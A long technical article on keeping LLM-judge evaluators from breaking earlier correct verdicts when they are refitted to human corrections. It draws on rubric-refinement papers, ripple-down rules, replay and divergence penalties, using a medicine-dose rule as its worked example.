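A recorded revision needs a dated standard, a reason, and new labels for every affected case. The entry for the dose rule might read: "From 3 March, a reply that gives a dose must also give the daily maximum. Policy change: users were taking repeat doses." The date lets the team judge verdicts from January by the standard that applied then. The reason shows that this was a policy change, not a labelling mistake, and helps the team find other affected cases.

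Shankar and colleagues suggest having people reassess outputs after they update their criteria, as teachers regrade earlier work after changing a rubric. Reassessing only the negative flips, the cases that count against the candidate, would bias the comparison in its favor. When there are only two verdicts, reversing the label on a negative flip makes it a positive flip. The reassessment would miss labels whose reversal turns a positive flip into a negative one, or a case that both rules got right into one that both got wrong.

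Suppose the new standard reverses the labels of 70 cases in the earlier 1,000-case comparison: 20 of the negative flips, 10 of the positive flips and 40 that both rules got right.

| | Old labels | Only negative flips relabelled | All affected cases relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still right | 800 | 800 | 760 |
| Negative flips | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Positive flips | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Still wrong | 80 | 80 | 120 |
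| Candidate's accuracy | 87% | 89% | 84% |
| Gain over current rule | 2 points | 6 points | 4 points |

Relabelling only the negative flips makes the candidate look 5 points more accurate than it is and inflates its gain by half. It also hides the 40 cases that the next refit needs to fix, in which both rules still apply the old standard.

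## Why fitting to new corrections breaks old verdicts

Some negative flips usually remain even after a team has corrected its labels and applied any new policy to every affected case. A few come from random variation in the judge. The refit causes the rest, in ways that depend on which part of the evaluation rule changed.

### New sentences reach old cases

The pharmacist's correction concerned one adult, but the judge applies the resulting sentence about label doses to every reply, including the one about the feverish child.

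The obvious remedy is to add a condition, such as "if the question is about an adult", but this works only if the judge follows it. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model writes a checklist for grading answers to a question and another marks each item. One checklist, for a question about the anaesthetic lidocaine, had an item that began "If the response mentions essential medicine status" and required the response to state that status correctly. The marking model failed an answer on this item even though the answer never mentioned essential medicine status.

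A judge can also ignore rule text that should change its verdict. In an experiment from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model rewrote the criteria for 1,000 health conversations to mean the opposite, while the conversations and responses stayed the same. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 17% to 32% did, depending on which of two language models was used. Some rewritten criteria may not have been true opposites, although the researchers checked them by hand. It therefore seems hard to predict from an edit's wording which verdicts will change. For example, a team that adds a sentence about children can't assume that the child's reply will now fail.

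*PReMISE* (2026) requires the model that refines a rubric to choose from a fixed list of edits, each aimed at a recurring kind of failure, so that it can't broaden the rubric unnoticed. An edit from the list can still affect cases that nobody considered.

A new sentence can also be too narrow. Suppose the pharmacist writes the reply she would have preferred, and it tells the user to take the tablets with food. If the team makes advice about food a requirement, the judge will start failing good replies about medicines that people can take on an empty stomach. In a similar step, Tkachenko and colleagues used one model to find flaws in answers by comparing them with an expert's reference answer, and another to turn those flaws into criteria. The criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, which risks penalising other correct answers. The researchers don't report how often this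 happened.

### Added criteria dilute existing ones

Many rubrics give points for each criterion:

score = points for the criteria met ÷ points for all criteria

Suppose the team replaces its dose rule with a scored checklist and passes any reply that earns at least 60% of the points. The checklist starts with two criteria: the dose suits the patient's age (5 points) and matches a label (3 points). The reply that gives the adult dose for a small child earns 3 of the 8 points, or 37.5%, and fails.

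After later corrections, the team adds two criteria worth 3 points each, for stating the daily maximum and for naming the active ingredient. If the child's reply does both, it now earns 9 of 14 points, or 64%, and passes. It still fails the age criterion, but that criterion's share of the points has dropped from 63% to 36%. The team could prevent this by making the age criterion compulsory. A judge that reads a plain-text rubric and gives one overall verdict has no visible weights, so nobody can calculate in advance how much new criteria will dilute an old one.

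An added criterion can also reward the wrong thing. The *Rubricon* system adds criteria to fill gaps in a checklist, then removes any criterion that a weak model's responses meet clearly more often than a strong model's. It also removes any criterion that a language model flags as one an evasive or poor response could meet.

In one worked case, a user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and can't breathe properly, and asks whether over-the-counter medicine will do. A rubric written by doctors gave Claude Sonnet 4.6's response a higher score than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, 0.338 against 0.208. The generated checklist started with the same ordering, then lost it and regained it:

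| Stage | Claude's lead over Gemini | Rank correlation with the doctors' rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Initial checklist | +0.042 | 0.613 |
| After adding four criteria | −0.024 | 0.420 |
| After pruning | +0.056 | 0.925 |

One added criterion penalised responses that state with certainty whether the friend has anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude's response said that he did, while Gemini's said "could be anaphylaxis". The doctors' rubric has no criterion about certainty, and in an emergency a clear statement is arguably better. Pruning removed this criterion along with two of the other additions and four of the original criteria, so the final checklist differs from the first. The correlations cover only eight responses, so they would be unstable anyway.

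Tkachenko and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their method. Across four sets of test questions, the average correlation with expert rubrics rose from 0.364 to 0.395 as the system added criteria, then to 0.408 after pruning. Additions therefore did more good than harm on average. *Rubricon* also writes its checklists without human corrections, so its results are evidence of how criteria interact, but not of how often a refit breaks verdicts.

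### Examples and trained weights spread a correction

A team can store the pharmacist's corrected reply as an example instead of writing a new sentence. But the child's reply mentions the same medicine, label and number of milligrams, so a judge shown the stored reply marked "pass" is probably more likely to pass the child's reply too. Retrieving the most similar examples could make this worse, because two replies can share nearly all their words but differ in the fact that should decide the verdict.

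Some indirect evidence suggests that similarity is an unreliable guide. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes GradeHITL, a system that grades short written answers and sends an expert questions about unclear parts of its rubric. When GradeHITL selected the expert's explanations by their similarity to the answer, it did better than random selection on only four of six exam questions. However, the explanations went to a model revising the rubric, not to the grader itself.

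With trained weights, a small calculation shows how a correction spreads. Take a very simple judge that checks three features of a reply, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent, and passes the reply if the score is above zero:

score = 1 − 2 × (states a dose) + 0 × (dose is on a label) + 0 × (patient is a child)

To fit the pharmacist's correction, a training step raises the weight of every feature that the corrected reply has. Suppose it raises each by 0.75. The corrected reply states a dose, and the dose is on a label, so the new formula is:

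score = 1 − 1.25 × (states a dose) + 0.75 × (dose is on a label) + 0 × (patient is a child)

| Reply | Right verdict | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the label dose to an adult | pass | −1 (fail) | 0.5 (pass) |
| Gives the adult label dose for a small child | fail | −1 (fail) | 0.5 (pass) |
| States a dose that appears on no label | fail | −1 (fail) | −0.25 (fail) |
| Describes the medicine and states no dose | pass | 1 (pass) | 1 (pass) |

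These are the same four verdicts the rewritten text rule gave. The score of the child's reply changed as much as that of the corrected reply because the child's reply has both features whose weights changed. The weight for children stayed at zero because the corrected case didn't involve a child. Another identical training step would raise the score of the unlabelled dose to 0.5, and the judge would pass that reply too.

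An LLM judge has billions of weights and no such tidy features, but a small training step on one case has a similar effect. It changes another case's score according to how much the two cases depend on the same weights. Xu and colleagues measured this kind of loss in their auditing judge under plain fine-tuning.

The mix of corrections matters too. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small language model worked as an agent by day, and each night the system trained an adapter for it on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Earlier research that Kongsilp cites found that adapters tend to forget less than full retraining does, but also learn less. Some agents still lost skills, and Kongsilp suggests that the training data covered those skills too unevenly. These were agents, not evaluators, but a month of corrections that all concern adults and painkillers could similarly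 make a trained judge worse at other cases.

### Rewriting a long prompt drops detail

After a year of refits, the dose rubric might contain dozens of conditions on age, alcohol, pregnancy and daily maximums. If a team asks a language model to add one more condition and return the whole rubric, the model may return a single paragraph about safe and accurate dosing. That paragraph would keep the rubric's general aim but could omit the sentence about small children.

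Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe an extreme loss of this kind, which they call context collapse. They observed it in an agent that carries out tasks in simulated apps, such as email, while a language model repeatedly rewrites the agent's accumulated notes. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes.

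This is a case study of one agent, so it doesn't show how often collapse happens. The team argues that the risk applies to any method in which a model rewrites everything at each step. Its own system avoids full rewrites by storing the notes as separate numbered items. A language model proposes new items and ordinary code merges them into the list, so adding an item about alcohol doesn't change the wording of the item about children. The new item can still affect the child's verdict, because the agent or judge reads the items together.

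Shortening a prompt doesn't always do harm. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent revise the instructions and code of another agent that performs command-line tasks. The original agent passed 27 of 89 tasks. One revised version, with instructions cut from seven lines to three and shorter tool descriptions, passed 33. The original seven lines can't have held nearly as much detail as 18,282 tokens, so there was less to lose.

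### A new model reads the same rule differently

One of MagicSchool's pass rates collapsed after a change of model, with no refit. The dose rule shows how two models reading the same sentence differently could cause this. A medicine's label may give children a smaller dose, or tell parents to ask a doctor, so one model might decide that the adult dose is not a "label dose" for a small child and correctly fail the reply. Another might check only that the number appears on the label and pass the reply, which would break an old verdict.

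Ursekar and colleagues tested how well edits transfer between models. A coding agent had improved agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, and the researchers then ran those edited agents on other models. On GAIA, a test of multi-step research, one set of edits raised the score from 15% to 22% on GPT-4.1 and from 8% to 16% on the much smaller Qwen3-4B. On Gemini 2.5 Flash the score fell from 26% to 21%, but that is a difference of about five of the 87 questions and could be chance. Larger gains transferred in some cases, such as a retail customer-service test where edits from the same kind of run added 24 points on GPT-4.1 and 22 on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

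If evaluators behave like these agents, some of the wording that a team fitted to its old judge can stop working when the model changes, and may cause new errors.

### Corrections are a biased sample

A team could catch all of these breakages by testing each candidate rule on enough earlier cases. But the labelled cases it has are often the corrections. The current rule got them all wrong by definition, so no candidate can produce a negative flip on them.

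Suppose an evaluator is right on 900 of 1,000 replies, and reviewers find and correct 50 of its 100 mistakes. The team then compares two candidates.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected cases now right (of 50) | 48 | 40 |
| Uncorrected mistakes now right (of 50) | 42 | 30 |
| Earlier correct verdicts broken (of 900) | 135 | 9 |
| Score on the corrections | 96% | 80% |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 replies | 85.5% | 96.1% |

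On the corrections alone, the team would choose A, which is worse than the 90% accurate rule it already has. If *a* is the current rule's accuracy, *f* the share of its mistakes that a candidate fixes and *b* the share of its correct verdicts that the candidate breaks, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *b*

The corrections give an estimate of *f*, the share of the current rule's mistakes that a candidate fixes, but no information about *b*, the share of its correct verdicts that the candidate breaks. The estimate of *f* is usually too high because the team fitted the candidate to those same corrections. The more accurate the current rule is, the more *b* matters. A candidate that fixes 90% of the mistakes can break up to 10% of the correct verdicts without lowering overall accuracy if the current rule is 90% accurate, but only 1.8% if it is 98% accurate.

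The corrections can also be biased toward one verdict. If reviewers read only the replies that the evaluator failed, as a team worried about false alarms might, every correction changes a fail to a pass. A rule that passes every reply, including those with dangerous doses, would then score 100% on the corrections.

Random variation makes a judge's errors look easier to fix than they are. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on a borderline reply in 70% of runs, and reviewers correct it only when it is wrong. If the team reruns the same judge on many such corrected replies, about 70% of the verdicts will be right, although nobody has changed the rule. To measure real improvement, the team should compare the new rule with a rerun of the current one on the same corrections, rather than assume the current one would still score zero.

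GradeHITL finds answers that it graded wrongly, asks an expert about the rubric, and uses some of the expert's explanations to add rules. Li and colleagues trained one component, a selector, to choose which explanations to use. The selector gains a point when the revised rubric corrects a wrong grade and loses a point when the grade is still wrong. Answers that were already graded correctly don't affect the score, so training doesn't discourage the selector from choosing an explanation that leads to a rule that makes those grades wrong.

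Other parts of GradeHITL may catch the damage. The system first tests each explanation on a validation set, and later keeps the revised rubrics that grade best, although the paper's main text doesn't specify which answers that comparison uses. On separate test answers, the full system graded between 72% and 91% correctly, depending on the exam question, which was 14 to 26 percentage points better than the same language model with an unoptimised prompt. The selector's blind spot didn't prevent large overall gains, but these accuracies don't measure how many correct grades the system lost.

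In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a model revises a rubric so that comments written from it match an expert's comments more closely. For each comment, the model receives the result and the criteria that produced the comment, so it has evidence of where a criterion helped and where it failed. This gives useful criteria some protection, but less than a score that falls when an earlier success is lost.

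User feedback can also be misleading, because users may not know whether an answer was right. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, simulated customers could see their conversation with an agent but not whether it had done the task. The system interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected to learn from were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. A parent might likewise thank the chatbot for the adult dose, and a team that treated thanks as a passing label would then fit its evaluator to pass that reply.

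Testing on a broader sample helps only if the sample is large enough. Ursekar and colleagues compared three revised versions of their command-line agent with the original, task by task:

| Version | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Total passed (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 27 |
| Type-checking fix, small prompt change | 10 | 7 | 30 |
| Type-checking fix, longer prompt | 6 | 6 | 27 |
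| Shortened prompt | 12 | 6 | 33 |

The version with the longer prompt showed no improvement over the original on all 89 tasks. While revising it, the coding agent had tested it on only 20 tasks, and it passed 9, or 45%, compared with the original's 30%. With 20 tasks, the standard error is about 10 points, so a result like this could easily be luck. The type-checking fix had removed a fault that crashed 11 of the original agent's tasks, but this version passed only one of those 11.

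The edits may not have caused all of the lost tasks. Each version was run only once, and an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. All three revised versions failed three tasks that the original had passed. Those tasks may be sensitive to the kind of edits the coding agent tends to make, or the original may have passed them by luck. Running the original several more times on the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

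## Adding exceptions without disturbing stored cases

Developers who wrote diagnostic rules by hand met the same problem in the 1980s. GARVAN-ES1 added comments to thyroid blood tests to help family doctors interpret them. It went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain. A small change to such a system can have large effects elsewhere in it, and GARVAN-ES1's developers added only about two rules a day.

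Compton and Jansen studied these difficulties and concluded that experts justify their decisions rather than report how they reached them, and that a justification is reliable only in the context where it is given. When the pharmacist noted that anyone can read the dose on the box, she was explaining why one reply to an adult was acceptable, and she wasn't thinking about children. Compton and Jansen's remedy, ripple-down rules, keeps each correction in its context. The expert leaves the faulty rule as it is, attaches an exception to it, and stores the case that prompted the exception, called its cornerstone case.

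Compton and Jansen rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 this way as about 550 simpler rules, and could add ten rules an hour. They may have worked faster partly because they already knew the system's diagnoses well.

The next system, PEIRS, commented on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that a trainee pathologist wrote its roughly 2,000 rules, about 200 of them before routine use began and the rest while it was in use. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS commented on about 100 of them. It went out of use because the hospital's new information system couldn't connect to it.

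Pacific Knowledge Systems, which members of the PEIRS group helped found, now sells the method to laboratories. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, pathologists typically take a minute or two to add a rule. One set of 3,000 rules took about 28 hours of work in its first year and about 10 hours or less in later years. Compton owns shares in the company, so independent figures would be more convincing, but these figures suggest that adding rules needn't get slower as a system grows.

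### Three corrections to the dose rule

*Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham, 2015) describes the basic version, which gives each case one verdict. The tree begins with a default rule that applies to every case. The software tests the exceptions to this rule in order until the case satisfies one, then tests that exception's own exceptions in the same way. When no further exception applies, the last rule the case satisfied gives the verdict.

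If the verdict is wrong, the expert compares the new case with the cornerstone case of the rule that gave it. She names a condition that is true of the new case and false of the cornerstone case. The software adds this condition and the right verdict as the last exception to the rule.

Suppose the dose evaluator starts with a default rule that passes every reply, and its cornerstone case is a reply that describes a medicine without stating a dose. The evaluator then passes a reply that states a dose found on no label. A reviewer changes the verdict to a fail and notes that, unlike the stored reply, this one states a dose.

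Next comes the reply that quotes the label dose to an adult. The new exception fails it, and the pharmacist corrects the verdict to a pass. The cornerstone case here is the reply with the unlabelled dose, so she names the condition "the dose is on a label". The third correction concerns the adult label dose for a small child, which the evaluator now passes. The cornerstone case is the reply to the adult, and the pharmacist names the condition "the patient is a small child". The finished tree is:

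```
Pass
  except if the reply states a dose: fail
    except if the dose is on a label: pass
      except if the patient is a small child: fail
```

The table gives the verdicts after each correction, and shows when each reply became a cornerstone case. The last reply never did.

| Reply | Right verdict | Default rule | First correction | Second correction | Third correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
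| Describes the medicine and states no dose | pass | pass (stored) | pass | pass | pass |
| States a dose that appears on no label | fail | pass | fail (stored) | fail | fail |
| Quotes the label dose to an adult | pass | pass | fail | pass (stored) | pass |
| Gives the adult label dose for a small child | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail (stored) |
| Gives the child's label dose for a small child | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |

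### Why every stored case keeps its verdict

Suppose rule R gives the wrong verdict on a new case, and the expert adds exception E at the end of R's list of exceptions. A case reaches E only if it reaches R, satisfies R's condition and satisfies none of R's earlier exceptions, which means that R decided the case before E was added. Every other case takes the same path as before and keeps its verdict.

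That leaves the stored cases that R decides, and the only one is R's own cornerstone case, because each cornerstone case gets its verdict from the rule it prompted. The expert chose a condition for E that is false of this case, so R still decides it. The new case satisfies E's condition, gets the corrected verdict and becomes E's cornerstone case. Each rule therefore still decides exactly one stored case, so the same argument applies to every later correction.

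A team may also want to store other cases that the evaluator got right. R might then produce the verdicts for several of them, and the new condition has to exclude them all. Gaines and Compton point out that a combination of conditions can always exclude them if the new case differs from each stored one in some recorded feature. If the new case has the same recorded features as a stored case but needs a different verdict, the expert can record a new feature that separates them.

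The proof also holds only if the stored cases stay fixed. Brameld, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules*, used the method to teach a program which goals to give simulated rescue teams after an earthquake. Their software stores a copy of the situation that prompted each rule, because the original record changes as the simulation continues. A dose evaluator would need to keep a copy of the label as it read on the day of the correction.

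The method protects wrong verdicts as much as right ones. Suppose the company adopts the daily-maximum policy, and the stored reply to the adult omits the maximum. If the pharmacist tries to fail a new reply for the same omission, her condition will also match the stored reply. She has to find another difference or decide that the stored verdict no longer applies. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, considers this a strength, since experts must either justify treating the new case differently or admit that they were wrong before.

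### Cases nobody stored

The proof doesn't cover the last reply in the table, which gives a small child the dose that the label recommends for children. The evaluator correctly passed this reply after the second correction, but the third correction made the evaluator fail it. The second correction had already changed the verdict on another unstored case, in which a child is given the adult dose.

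An update can lower accuracy while keeping every stored verdict. Suppose the rule that passes label doses decides 1,200 of 10,000 replies, and 60 of those concern small children. If 15 of the 60 give the adult dose and 45 give the right children's dose, the third correction fixes 15 wrong verdicts but makes 45 correct ones wrong. Accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points, although all four cornerstone cases still get the right verdict.

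The pharmacist could have avoided this with the condition "the dose is too high for the patient's age". But neither condition is true of the reply to the adult, so comparing the two cases wouldn't have told her which was better. Compton, Cao and Kerr warn in *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (edited by Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues) that an expert who made the first rule too general may well do the same with the exception. They add that testing is only as good as the cases available, which is a reason to keep a broader regression set alongside the cornerstone cases.

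Even so, damage is easier to find in the tree than after a rubric edit. A new exception can change only the verdicts that one rule used to give, so the team can run the new tree on unlabelled replies and read the 60 whose verdicts changed. After a rubric edit, any of the 10,000 verdicts might be different.

Courts face a similar choice when they distinguish a precedent. A judge who doesn't want to follow an earlier ruling can point to a fact that makes the present case different, which narrows the earlier rule but leaves the earlier outcome in place. The precedent corresponds to the cornerstone case, and the new fact corresponds to the exception's condition. Unlike a court, the software accepts any difference without an explanation. If the child's reply happened to mention a brand name and the adult's didn't, "mentions a brand name" would satisfy the proof. A team could prevent this by requiring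 the same kind of general reason that it requires for revising a verdict.

Results from GARVAN-ES1 give some idea of how hand-written exceptions handle new cases. Gaines and Compton cite an experiment that split 9,514 thyroid cases into 8,000 for building the rules and 1,514 for testing them. The 550 hand-written rules got 2.8% of the test cases wrong, about the same as the 2.71% for a decision tree learned from the data. These error rates are for new cases, so they don't show how many correct verdicts each added rule broke.

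Errors can also increase as cases change. Gaines and Compton divided a larger set of 43,472 cases, covering about ten years, into eight consecutive batches. The ripple-down rules that a program built from the first batch misclassified 4.34% of the second batch and 12.27% of the last. The hospital had changed its procedures over that time, so keeping old verdicts intact would not have prevented the increase.

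Rules whose conditions are chosen by an expert may handle unfamiliar cases better than statistical methods do. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes an IBM project that compared ways of cleaning up Indian street addresses. Ripple-down rules and statistical methods did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the examples, but the rules did much better on addresses from all over India. The survey gives no figures. Its explanation, that the rules reflected an understanding of what an address should look like, is a guess.

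### Narrow exceptions, repeated rules and the order of cases

Experts can make an exception safer by adding conditions, but it will then correct fewer future mistakes. In one example from Gaines and Compton, a new thyroid case differed from the cornerstone case in three ways. The expert could have required all three as conditions but chose only one, that the patient was sick. Rules in the full hand-written system had 1.3 conditions on average. This suggests that the expert usually added only enough conditions to separate two cases, which makes overly broad exceptions more likely. An exception that copied every detail of the child's reply would be too narrow, and would leave nearly all other unsafe doses for children uncorrected.

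Because experts add rules one case at a time, they may repeat themselves. The trainer in Brameld and colleagues' study used three separate rules to direct fire crews to put out a burning building, one for each stage of the fire. For GARVAN-ES1's 9,514 cases, an expert wrote 550 rules, while a program with access to all the data at once needed only 174. Counting rules exaggerates the repetition, however, because the difference in total conditions was smaller, with 731 in the expert's rules and 478 in the program's.

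The order in which cases arrive affects the tree as well. Suppose the child's reply had prompted the first correction to the dose evaluator, and the unlabelled dose the second. The pharmacist could have written:

```
Pass
  except if the patient is a small child: fail
  except if the reply states a dose that is on no label: fail
```

This tree has one rule fewer and gives the right verdict on the first four replies in the table. But it fails a reply that tells a parent to take the child to a doctor and states no dose, which the original tree passes. The evaluator never gets the reply to the adult wrong in this sequence, so nobody stores that reply, and a later correction could make its verdict wrong.

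### Cases with more than one conclusion

The basic method stops at the first exception that applies, which is awkward for an evaluator that looks for several kinds of failure. A reply might contain both an unsafe dose and a made-up source. Richards describes a variant, multiple-classification ripple-down rules, that follows every exception that applies. The last satisfied rule on each path gives a conclusion, so the evaluator can report both failures.

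This reduces some repetition. In an example from Richards, an expert has taught a system to name five animals and then wants it to state each one's class, such as mammal. A single-conclusion tree would need ten rules, and the variant needs eight. But the same wrong conclusion can now come from several paths, each of which needs its own exception. Richards reports that experts usually need only two or three corrections, and that commercial software can copy an exception to the other paths automatically.

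Checking one cornerstone case is no longer enough, because a rule at the top level applies to every reply. Compton, Cao and Kerr's procedure (in the proceedings edited by Kang and colleagues) reruns the stored cases after each addition. If a case's verdict has changed when it shouldn't have, the expert adds a condition to the new rule to exclude that case. Suppose the company decides to fail advice about painkillers that ignores a user's drinking. If the pharmacist's first condition is "the reply does not mention alcohol", the rerun will show that the stored reply to the adult now fails. She can then add the condition "the user says they have been drinking".

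### When a language model checks the conditions

GARVAN-ES1's conditions tested recorded facts, such as whether a hormone level was high, so the software got the same result each time it checked a stored case. A dose evaluator would probably need a language model to decide whether a reply is about a small child. The model could return yes on one run and no on the next for the same reply, so the proof would no longer guarantee the verdict.

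If a stored case goes through *m* checks, and each has an independent probability *p* of giving the same answer as before, then:

chance that every answer stays the same = *p*^*m*

With *p* = 99% and three checks, as for the child's reply, the chance that all three answers stay the same is about 97%. Across 200 such cases, about six would have at least one changed answer on each run, and the chance that none would is about 0.2%. Some changed answers would leave the verdict the same, so these figures slightly overstate the losses.

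New exceptions also put old cases at risk, even when the exceptions' conditions are well chosen. Each exception to a rule adds a question to which the model must answer "no" for the rule's cornerstone case. If the model has a 99% chance of answering each question correctly, its chance of getting all 20 right after 20 exceptions is about 82%.

Asking the model each question five times and taking the majority answer would cut a 1% error rate to about one in 100,000, if the errors were independent. Repetition doesn't help when the model consistently misreads a condition, as the marking model in *Rubricon* may have done with the condition about essential medicine status. The team can catch this kind of error by testing the new condition on the cornerstone case before adopting it, but needs to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

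The model also has to check each condition in a separate call. If the team pastes the whole tree into one prompt, a new exception can affect cases that would never have reached it in the tree, just as a new rubric sentence can. Separate calls avoid this, but a reply may need a dozen of them instead of one. Ordinary code can check some conditions, such as whether a reply contains a number followed by "mg", and will always give the same answer for a stored reply.

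## Updating learned judges with replay, penalties and memory

Ripple-down rules protect stored cases because a new exception can change only the verdicts of one rule. Judges that use trained weights or one long rubric have no such tree of rules. Researchers have tried four other ways to limit the damage to earlier correct verdicts: replaying earlier cases during training, penalising the new model for departing from the old one's predictions, allowing only certain edits to a rubric, and storing corrections in a memory without changing the rule.

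### Replay and a penalty for changed predictions

Replay means training again on selected earlier cases together with the new corrections. For example, after the pharmacist's correction, the three-feature judge described earlier wrongly passed the adult dose for a small child. If the team also replays the child's reply with its correct label, the judge gets it wrong, so a training step lowers the weights of all that reply's three features by 0.75. This undoes the correction, so the team trains on the adult's reply again.

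| Training step | Weight: states a dose | Weight: dose on a label | Weight: child | Adult's reply | Child's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refit | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 (fail) | −1 (fail) |
| Correction | −1.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 (pass) | 0.5 (pass) |
| Replay | −2 | 0 | −0.75 | −1 (fail) | −1.75 (fail) |
| Correction again | −1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.5 (pass) | −0.25 (fail) |

Both verdicts are now right, because the replayed case led the judge to use the feature for children. But the judge would fail a reply that gives a small child the correct children's dose, because that reply has the same three features and no similar case was replayed.

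The penalty compares the two models' predictions. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the possible verdicts *v*:

divergence = Σ p_old(*v*) × ln(p_old(*v*) / p_new(*v*))

Suppose the old judge gave the child's reply a 90% chance of failing. If the new judge gives it 80%, the divergence is 0.04, and if it gives 50%, the divergence is 0.37. The calculation needs no human label, so a team can apply the penalty to any reply it has on file. But the penalty also preserves the old judge's mistakes. On the adult's reply, it pushes the new judge away from the pharmacist's verdict.

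A training run can use both methods by minimising one loss, averaged over the new and replayed cases:

loss = *w* × (−ln p_new(right verdict)) + *k* × divergence

The first part is small when the new judge gives the right verdict a high probability. The weight *w* sets how much a replayed case counts compared with a new correction, and *k* sets how heavily the new judge is penalized for departing from the old one's predictions.

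### Earlier methods for classifiers

Yan and colleagues' positive-congruent training makes the penalty depend on whether the old model was right. They retrained an image classifier and penalised differences from the old model's outputs six times as heavily on images that the old model had labelled correctly. The negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. An equal penalty on every image reduced the negative flip rate only to 3.90%, and a penalty on only the images the old model had labelled correctly reduced it to 5.25%. The team attributes this last result to the new model needing to learn the old one's behaviour from all of its outputs.

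Two simpler remedies were unreliable. On a second set of images, giving extra training weight to cases the old model got right raised the negative flip rate from 7.8% to 11.1%. Starting the new model from the old model's weights didn't prevent negative flips either.

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, studied text classifiers that had gained new training data. They trained the old model further on the old and new data, then blended the two sets of weights:

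final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × retrained weights

They report up to three times fewer negative flips without loss of accuracy. In all but one of their experiments, some α above zero matched the accuracy of ordinary retraining. Blending adds no computation when the model runs, but a team needs selection cases to choose α. Blending also can't add information missing from both models. The three-feature judge scores the adult's and the child's replies equally both before and after refitting on the pharmacist's correction alone, so every blend gives them the same verdict.

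### VERA's reliability score

In VERA, Xu and colleagues apply replay and the penalty to LLM judges. They also estimate how reliable each verdict is and use that estimate to decide which cases matter most.

The estimate comes from the model's activations, the long list of numbers inside the network just before it gives its verdict. For cases that the judge called critical, VERA takes the average activations where the judge was right and subtracts the average where it was wrong. This gives a direction that points from wrong verdicts towards right ones. VERA computes a separate direction for cases called non-critical, because a single direction could end up measuring which verdict the judge gave rather than whether it was right. The reliability score is the cosine of the angle between a new case's activations and the direction for its verdict.

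One way to test such a score is to measure how often it ranks a randomly chosen correct verdict above a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. With the 8-billion-parameter (8B) judge, before any training on the private auditing task, VERA's score did so 81% of the time, against 59% for the probability that the judge gave its own verdict. After training on the task, the two were almost equal, at 86.7% and 85.7%. VERA's updates start from a judge that has already had this training, so the method uses the score after most of its advantage has disappeared.

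### How VERA updates the judge

When a batch of human-verified verdicts arrives, VERA trains on it together with the replayed cases. A replayed case has 0.15 times the weight of a new one. The divergence penalty has strength 0.02 on replayed cases and on new cases the judge already had right. On new cases the judge had wrong, the strength is only 0.002, so the penalty barely hinders learning from the corrections.

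A third term in the loss lowers the probability of each wrong verdict the judge gave. Its weight is up to five times as large for the least reliable verdicts as for the most reliable ones, and it triples if the judge missed a critical case.

After training, VERA recalculates its directions, because training has changed the activations. It then chooses which cases to keep for replay. It converts each reliability score into an estimated probability that the verdict was right, then calculates:

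surprise = |1 if the verdict was right, or 0 if wrong − estimated probability of being right|

If VERA gave a verdict a 90% chance of being right and it was wrong, its surprise is 0.9. A correct verdict given a 20% chance scores 0.8, and a wrong one given a 40% chance scores 0.4. The most surprising cases go into the memory and stay there for later rounds. The 8B judge kept 1% of cases, which came to 747 after four batches, compared with about 65,000 in the original training data alone.

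### Results on the auditing task

The table shows the 8B judge's scores after the four batches. Recall is the share of critical cases that the judge caught. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of its critical verdicts that were correct.

| Judge | Earlier cases: recall | Earlier cases: F1 | Later cases: recall | Later cases: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 85.8% | 78.8% | 65.7% | 58.8% |
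| Periodic fine-tuning | 72.5% | 77.4% | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| VERA | 86.0% | 79.1% | 72.7% | 66.1% |

After fine-tuning, the judge's recall on the later cases fell but its F1 rose, so its precision must have improved a good deal. Looking only at recall would suggest that fine-tuning made the judge forget and that VERA prevented this.

Every published recall figure for the later cases is a multiple of 1/99, so there were almost certainly 99 critical cases among the 894. Recall and F1 then give the number of false alarms. A similar calculation, using the balanced accuracies that Xu and colleagues also publish, suggests about 770 critical cases among the 2,634 earlier ones, so the counts for the earlier cases are estimates.

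| Judge | Earlier: critical cases caught | Earlier: false alarms | Earlier: accuracy | Later: critical cases caught | Later: false alarms | Later: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 660 | 250 | 86.5% | 65 | 57 | 89.8% |
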